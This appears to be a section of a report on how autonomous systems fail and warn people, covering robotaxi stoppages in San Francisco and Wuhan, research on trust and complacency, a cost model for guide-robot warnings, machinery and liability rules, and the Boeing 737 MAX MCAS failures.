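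The stopped cars got in the way of the emergency response. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m., Lurie wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Mawakana later said that the reported locations were clear before 7 p.m., but she didn't tell the mayor this until 8:24 p.m., after they had spoken by phone. The service resumed a day later.

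City officials also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. At four or more intersections, police officers had to help clear the cars, sometimes by moving the cars themselves. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it tries to limit how often they need to.

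According to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Someone then has to move them in the right order, which is difficult when remote agents handle each car separately.

Stopping to ask was a reasonable precaution for any one car, but it caused harm when many cars did it at once on roads that emergency crews needed. In terms of the warning rule, a needless stop did much more harm during the blackout than on a normal day, but the cars didn't become less cautious to account for this. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of questions, but it also removes some of the human checks that the company had introduced for safety.

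Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. A company could both give cars a way to clear the road themselves and keep extra remote agents for those that can't.

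### Later stoppages in US cities

The software changes after the blackout didn't prevent stoppages with other causes. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday traffic in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car that is waiting safely may later be unable to move out of the way, so a fallback that involves waiting needs a time limit.

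In November, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, as Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports. Earlier that year, the company had recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water. Stopping is less dangerous than driving into the water, but it still blocks other traffic. In Austin, a single stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism.

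Politicians have begun to treat stopping as a hazard that needs its own rules. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked California for standards covering robotaxis during major events and emergencies. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes proposed federal standards that would keep the cars from blocking emergency crews.

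### The Wuhan stoppage

The largest stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and local media reported that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours, as The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* recounts. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

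The passengers could open the doors, but this was little help to those on fast roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, by the journalist Wang, describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and about 30 minutes passed before he heard a recorded message about a "network issue".

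Another passenger saw a message on the screen moments after the car stopped, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return. The message said that the driving system was behaving abnormally and that staff should arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. The message was prompt and fairly clear, but the company couldn't meet the five-minute estimate when so many cars needed help at once.

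Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, and Baidu had not published a detailed cause by September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than experienced a driving software failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology column from 凤凰网, states that the lost connection triggered a "minimal-risk" response, in which each car stopped where it was. This is plausible, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed it.

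If this account is right, the fallback itself caused most of the disruption, because it responded to a shared failure as if each car had failed alone. If each of 1,000 cars stopped for ten minutes once a week, at random times, an average of about one would be stopped at any moment, and recovery staff could easily cope. A common-cause failure can stop 100 at once, leaving the same staff with 100 times as many cars to deal with.

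Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The car on the ring road stood in traffic for some time before its emergency system responded. It then left the main carriageway, which suggests that it could still move and that there was somewhere better to stop.

After the stoppage, Chinese regulators suspended new permits for driverless cars and halted Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were available again by July. In August, Apollo Go cars reappeared in some of Wuhan's outer districts.

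凤凰网 also describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a car to respond sensibly using only its onboard systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. Guide robots need the same ability because a fire can easily take down a building's network. If every robot in a hotel relies on one server and stops when that server fails, the robots could block a corridor on each floor within seconds.

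### People working with unresponsive robots

A robot can also fail by ignoring the people who need it. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) studied this with 22 people in a former department store in Bristol: 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant worked with two small wheeled robots to check a building for gas leaks after an imaginary fire. Hidden researchers steered the robots, and none of the participants interviewed suspected it.

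The participants used a tablet to scan ten codes that stood for gas valves. They could handle five of them by themselves, for one point each. The other five needed a robot to come and scan a second code, which earned five points. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet first showed "Possible communications problem" and then, whenever someone called, "Robot is unavailable". Both robots kept driving around the room during this time.

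People whose robots stopped responding sent about 35 messages on average, compared with 12 in the other group. They took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds, and trusted the robots less afterwards. But they didn't complete significantly fewer joint tasks, probably because most were willing to return to those tasks once the robots responded again.

Participants' most common first reaction was to call the other robot. That would have made sense if only one had failed, but the outage affected both. Some people stood still and kept pressing the button, while others carried on with the valves they could check alone. In interviews, some participants called the robots rude or selfish, and others assumed the robots were busy with something more important. One person first suspected a communications error but began to question the robots' integrity after three or four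 unanswered calls.

The robots' behaviour made these misunderstandings more likely because they looked as though they were working, and the messages left out that both were out of reach, how long this might last and what to do in the meantime. A message such as "Neither robot can help right now. Check the valves you can reach alone" would have given people the most urgent information. The experiment can't show how much this would have helped, because everyone in the outage group saw the same brief messages and each group had only about 11 people.

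When the connection returned, some participants were willing to rely on the robots again, but less than before. One went back to "half trust", knowing that a robot could suddenly cut out for a long time. That much trust is sensible for someone searching a building for gas leaks with a robot that has just been out of reach for three minutes.

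## How reliability and warnings affect each other

People who watch a machine work well tend to stop checking it, which researchers call *complacency*. They may therefore be watching a more reliable robot less closely when it fails. People can also learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Changing either the robot's reliability or its warnings therefore affects how useful the other is.

### Why people stop checking

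In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people had to notice when an automated system failed during four 30-minute sessions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures than the others.

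When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varying. They missed failures when they had other work to do at the same time. A supervisor watching one guide robot might therefore notice a wrong turn that the same person would miss while watching six robots and answering the phone. Because the experiment compared constant with varying reliability, it shows the effect of constant reliability more directly than the effect of high reliability.

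*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent *automation bias*, which leads people to miss problems that a decision aid hasn't flagged or to follow its wrong advice. A hotel therefore can't rely on telling its staff to watch the robot. Drills in which the robot is made to malfunction might help more than drills in which it always works, since staff would at least practise noticing malfunctions.

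Researchers often cite *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) for the finding that people monitor a machine less when they trust it more. Lee and colleagues repeated this study of a simulated process plant in 2021 and got different results. This is a reason to be careful about inferring how closely people watch a machine from how much they say they trust it, though one failed replication doesn't disprove the original finding.

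Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators out of practice for emergencies has also reappeared in work on software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, weakens the skills needed to supervise them. This leaves people less prepared for the rare events in which their oversight matters most.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

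If people do less as a machine does more, they should be less prepared when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after a failure.

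The meta-analysis found that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown. The second correlation was −0.90 in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. A guide robot chooses the route, so this result would be worrying if it were well supported, but it comes from only two experiments.

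In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

The two researchers then looked for the effect among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation didn't worsen their performance in the failure scenarios, and their awareness of the situation improved.

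Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of automation, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the automated system that helped the crews kept working. It is hardly surprising that a working aid helps people deal with a broken valve. They also noted that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

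The objection about the valve is a good one, because the question for a guide robot is what happens when the robot itself fails. But the objection doesn't confirm the effect among experts, which remains untested. Research on partly automated cars hasn't resolved the issue either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed.

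Evacuees resemble the students more than the nuclear crews, since they have no expertise to rely on. They may also pay less attention to the building while a robot leads them. In the staged fire, few participants noticed the exit sign. If following a robot keeps people from learning where the exits are, abandoning it becomes more harmful the longer they have followed it.

### Trust based on too little evidence

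Reliability and warnings would be easier to combine if people had *calibrated trust*, meaning that their reliance on a robot rose and fell with its actual reliability. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and found that a robot's performance influenced trust more than any other factor they could measure.

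The correlation between a robot's performance and people's trust was 0.34, which means performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. The correlation for attributes such as the robot's personality and how close it stood was 0.03. In experiments that changed the robot's performance, trust differed by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but that figure comes from only two studies. Almost all the research measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction, instead of observing what they did.

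Poor performance can also make people unwilling to use a robot at all. Hancock and colleagues give the example of SWORD, a military robot deployed in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

Trust can follow performance only if people can tell how well a robot performs, and they tend to judge this too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 students in virtual reality. Every four seconds, a robot arm sorted an object into one of two bins, and it chose the correct bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants pressed a button when they felt they understood the arm's reliability, which might then change. They pressed it again when they noticed a change, and a third time when they were confident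 about the new level.

Participants typically said they were confident after watching only five to seven objects. They then reported whether the robot had improved, worsened or stayed the same.

| What happened to the robot's reliability | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No change | 36% |
| Changed by 25 percentage points | 48% |
| Changed by 50 percentage points | 67% |

When the robot didn't change, participants did hardly better than guessing among three answers, which would be right 33% of the time. Those who watched longer tended to be right more often.

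Furuya and colleagues also compared participants with a simple counting rule, which reports an improvement when the robot succeeds with at least four of six objects. When reliability rose from 50% to 75%, the rule would have been right 83% of the time, while participants were right 50% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to participants, because the rule would also have reported an improvement 34% of the time when reliability stayed at 50%. Even so, the participants' judgements were poor.

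Guide robots would be much harder to judge because the differences that matter are smaller. A robot that fails on 1 mission in 100 has a 90% chance of completing ten drills without a failure, and one that fails on 1 in 1,000 has a 99% chance. Staff who have seen ten good drills can't tell the two apart. Even a robot that fails on 1 mission in 10 would complete all ten about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Experience alone can't give people calibrated trust in a machine they rarely see working, so they need test results beforehand or a warning when the robot malfunctions.

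### Calculating the value of a warning system

The earlier rule for when to warn assumed that everyone obeys warnings and otherwise follows the robot. To drop that assumption, let *r* be the chance that people follow a robot that gives no warning, and *s* the chance that they follow one that is warning them to leave. As before, *q*, *d* and *f* are the rates of failures, detections and false alarms, *L* is the harm of following a failing robot, and *K* is the harm of abandoning a working one.

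The table gives the expected added harm in each case.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is failing | rL | [ds + (1 − d)r]L |
| Robot is working | (1 − r)K | [f(1 − s) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]K |

When a robot with a warning system fails, it detects the failure with probability *d*, and people then follow it with probability *s*. If it misses the failure, they follow it with probability *r*, as they would without a warning system. The same reasoning applies to false alarms on sound missions. Weighting the first row by *q* and the second by 1 − *q*, then subtracting the total with warnings from the total without them, gives the harm that the warning system prevents per mission:

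(r − s) × [q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·K]

The expression in square brackets is the balance between useful warnings and false alarms. The factor (r − s) measures how much a warning changes what people do. If people ignore warnings, s equals r and the system achieves nothing, however good its detector is.

Suppose 95% of people follow a silent robot and 20% follow one that tells them to leave. With the earlier values (d = 0.9, f = 0.05, L = 100 and K = 5), a robot that fails on 1 mission in 100 gives

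0.75 × (0.9 − 0.2475) ≈ 0.49 units of harm prevented per mission.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same warning system *adds* about 0.12 units of harm. The next table shows the total added harm per mission at three failure rates.

| Robot fails on | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission in 100 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 1 mission in 200 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 mission in 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

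For the least reliable of these robots, adding warnings prevents about as much harm (0.49 units) as halving the failure rate (0.47). Doing both prevents 0.62 units, well below the sum of 0.96, because warnings can't reduce harm from failures that no longer happen. Avoiding one failure prevents about 95 units of harm if the robot gives no warnings, but only about 27 if it does, because people would have escaped most of those failures anyway.

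Without warnings, almost three-quarters of the harm with the most reliable robot comes from people who refuse to follow it while it is working. At the same detection rate, its warning system would reduce harm only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.8%. A manufacturer that makes a robot more reliable should therefore also recalibrate its warning system.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every failure does the same harm, and that anyone who obeys a correct warning or refuses to follow a failing robot avoids all of it. It also assumes that people can't tell a true warning from a false one, or a silent failure from normal operation, so *r* and *s* are the same in both cases. The 20% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured *s* for a real guide robot. If 70% of people kept following a robot that told them to leave, the gain from warnings would fall from 0.49 to 0.16.

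### How experience changes the calculation

Complacency raises *r*. Suppose a robot fails on 1 mission in 100, and people follow it on 70% of the missions where it fails. An improved version fails on 1 mission in 200, but people follow it on 95% of the missions where it fails. The number of missions on which people follow a failing robot then drops from 70 in 10,000 to about 48, so greater trust cancels part of the benefit of halving the failure rate.

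Still, a higher *r* can help, because people also follow the robot more often when it is right. In this example, following it is the better choice if its chance of failing is below 4.8%. Complacency becomes dangerous when conditions change and people don't notice. If dense smoke raised the robot's failure rate to 1 in 10, people accustomed to clear corridors would keep following a robot they ought to leave.

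A warning prevents more harm when people are complacent, provided they still obey it. The warning system prevents 0.33 units of harm per mission at *r* = 0.7 and 0.49 at *r* = 0.95. But people who have seen a robot succeed many times may also find its warning harder to believe. If *s* rises as much as *r*, the warning system prevents no more harm than it did before.

False alarms raise *s* through the cry-wolf effect. If staff became so used to them that 60% kept following a robot despite its warning, the gain would fall from 0.49 to 0.23. This drop would come from false alarms in drills, before any fire, and would add to the harm the formula already counts.

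Adding a warning system can itself raise *r*, because people may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. They would often be right, since the robot that fails on 1 mission in 100 has only about a 1 in 940 chance of failing when its monitor gives no warning. But a monitor blinded by smoke also gives no warning, and people would trust it just as much.

### When each option deserves more effort

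Warnings are most useful when the robot can detect its failures and people understand the warning, have time to react and know another way out. In the table, one of these conditions changes at a time for the robot that fails on 1 mission in 100.

| Situation | Harm that warnings prevent per mission |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.49 |
| Half the harm has happened before the warning | 0.15 |
| People know no other way out (K = 50) | −1.18 |
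| A trained recipient follows only 5% of warned robots (s = 0.05) | 0.59 |
| The robot detects only 30% of failures (d = 0.3) | 0.04 |

Halving the failure rate would prevent 0.46 to 0.47 units in every row. That is far more than warnings prevent when they come late or the robot misses most of its failures, but less than they prevent when the recipient is trained.

If people have no other way out, the warning system does more harm than having none, because each false alarm strands people who were safe. The designer could raise the warning threshold, but giving people an alternative, such as lit exit signs that work without the robot, would help more. This would reduce *K* and probably *s*, since people are more likely to leave a robot if they can see where to go.

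The monitoring experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing rare failures while doing other work. A clear alarm relieves them of that task, so a trained person is useful for responding to warnings rather than for watching constantly.

The choice also depends on what each improvement costs and how well engineers can prove that it works. Showing that a robot fails on fewer than 1 mission in 200 takes about 600 missions without a failure. Engineers can test a monitor faster by causing failures, for example by covering a camera or loading an old map. But these tests measure *d* only for failures that somebody thought of. If the most likely remaining failures are ones nobody has anticipated, engineers should assume a much lower *d* and put more effort into simplifying the robot or restricting where it works.

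For a robot guiding hotel guests, this suggests putting reliability first. Guests have little time, no training and often no alternative in mind, and an outdated map can cause both the robot and its monitor to fail. Warnings to a supervisor are worth developing at the same time, because a false alarm there does little harm. Warnings to guests become worthwhile once the building offers a visible alternative to following the robot and false alarms are rare enough relative to how often the robot fails.

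### The order in machinery standards

Machinery engineers already follow a similar order. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, sets out three steps. Designers first remove hazards or reduce risks through the design itself. They then add protective measures such as guards and automatic stops, and finally tell users about the risks that remain. Warning lights and sirens belong to the last step, which the standard doesn't allow as a substitute for the first two.

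For a guide robot, safe design would include limiting its speed and weight so that it can't injure anyone it bumps into. A sensor that stops it before it leads people into heat would be a protective measure, and a red lamp would be information. A failure detector's category depends on what the robot does with its output. If the robot responds to a detected failure by folding its arms, moving to the wall and stopping, people are protected even if they don't recognise the signal, whereas a lamp alone protects them only if they notice it and act on it.

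This order is reasonable even though warnings prevented slightly more harm in the calculation than halving the failure rate did. That result depended on a guess that 80% of people would leave when told to. If only 30% left, warnings would prevent a third as much harm, while halving the failure rate would prevent just as much as before. A designer who doesn't know how strangers will react to a warning has good reason to start with measures that don't depend on their reaction.

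The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers, in this order, to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible, protect people against the risks they can't eliminate, and inform users about the risks that remain. A mobile guide robot would probably count as machinery under these rules.

However, the regulation also requires unsupervised machinery to give a suitable sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people. Warning signals must be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and operators must be able to check at any time that the warning devices work. A remote supervisor must also be able to receive information from autonomous mobile machinery, including alerts about dangerous situations that need intervention. These duties apply in addition to the duty to design the machine safely, so a manufacturer can't choose between safe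 design and warnings, as the "either … or" of the 2016 conclusion might suggest.

### Liability for missing warnings

Courts can also hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. The manufacturer of a guide robot that couldn't recognise closed staircases would therefore have to consider warning the owner, even if every part worked.

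A warning doesn't necessarily excuse a bad design. The commentary to the 1998 *Restatement* states that manufacturers should generally adopt a reasonable safer design rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. Under the more lenient 1965 version, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe when they did was not considered defective. In the calculation, this means assuming that *s* is zero, but people's behaviour around robots gives little support for that assumption.

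The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, takes a similar approach. According to its recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to prevent it. A robot sold to lead people out of fires could come under this provision, and a notice in the lobby about its limits would then be a weak defence.

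Liability may nevertheless encourage too many warnings. An injured guest can point to a warning that a robot didn't give, but would find it harder to trace the injury to earlier false alarms that led staff to ignore the robot. A cautious manufacturer might therefore set its robots to warn too readily, reducing its legal risk but increasing the danger to evacuees. The 1998 *Restatement* recognises part of this problem, noting in its commentary that warnings about obvious risks can make people pay less attention to important ones.

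### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when a manufacturer neglects both reliability and warnings. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both aircraft, which were Boeing 737 MAXs, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading.

Boeing added the system, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

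On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). The failure was easy to detect because the right-hand sensor worked. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS could have switched itself off whenever they disagreed, because the aircraft could fly without it.

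Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that the alert didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the problem in 2017, planned to fix it in a 2020 software update, and didn't tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until after the first crash.

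The alert might not have saved Flight 610 once it was in the air. The pilots were already dealing with several other alerts and a shaking control column. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they would not have known from a message about disagreeing sensors what was pushing the nose down or how to stop it.

The alert could have helped mechanics more than pilots. The aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, and that crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, partly because that crew couldn't report it and mechanics couldn't use it to find the faulty sensor. A mechanic would have had training, time and the safe option of keeping the aircraft on the ground.

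In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on pilots to make up for the weakness in the design. The House committee found that the company had assumed pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the tail motor but allowed the aircraft to keep flying with the original MCAS. The main protection was now information to users, the last step in the machinery standard. The House investigation revealed that an internal FAA analysis had projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for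 them to move the tail far enough by hand.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the design. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up. The FAA also required a working disagreement alert on every aircraft and simulator training for every MAX pilot.
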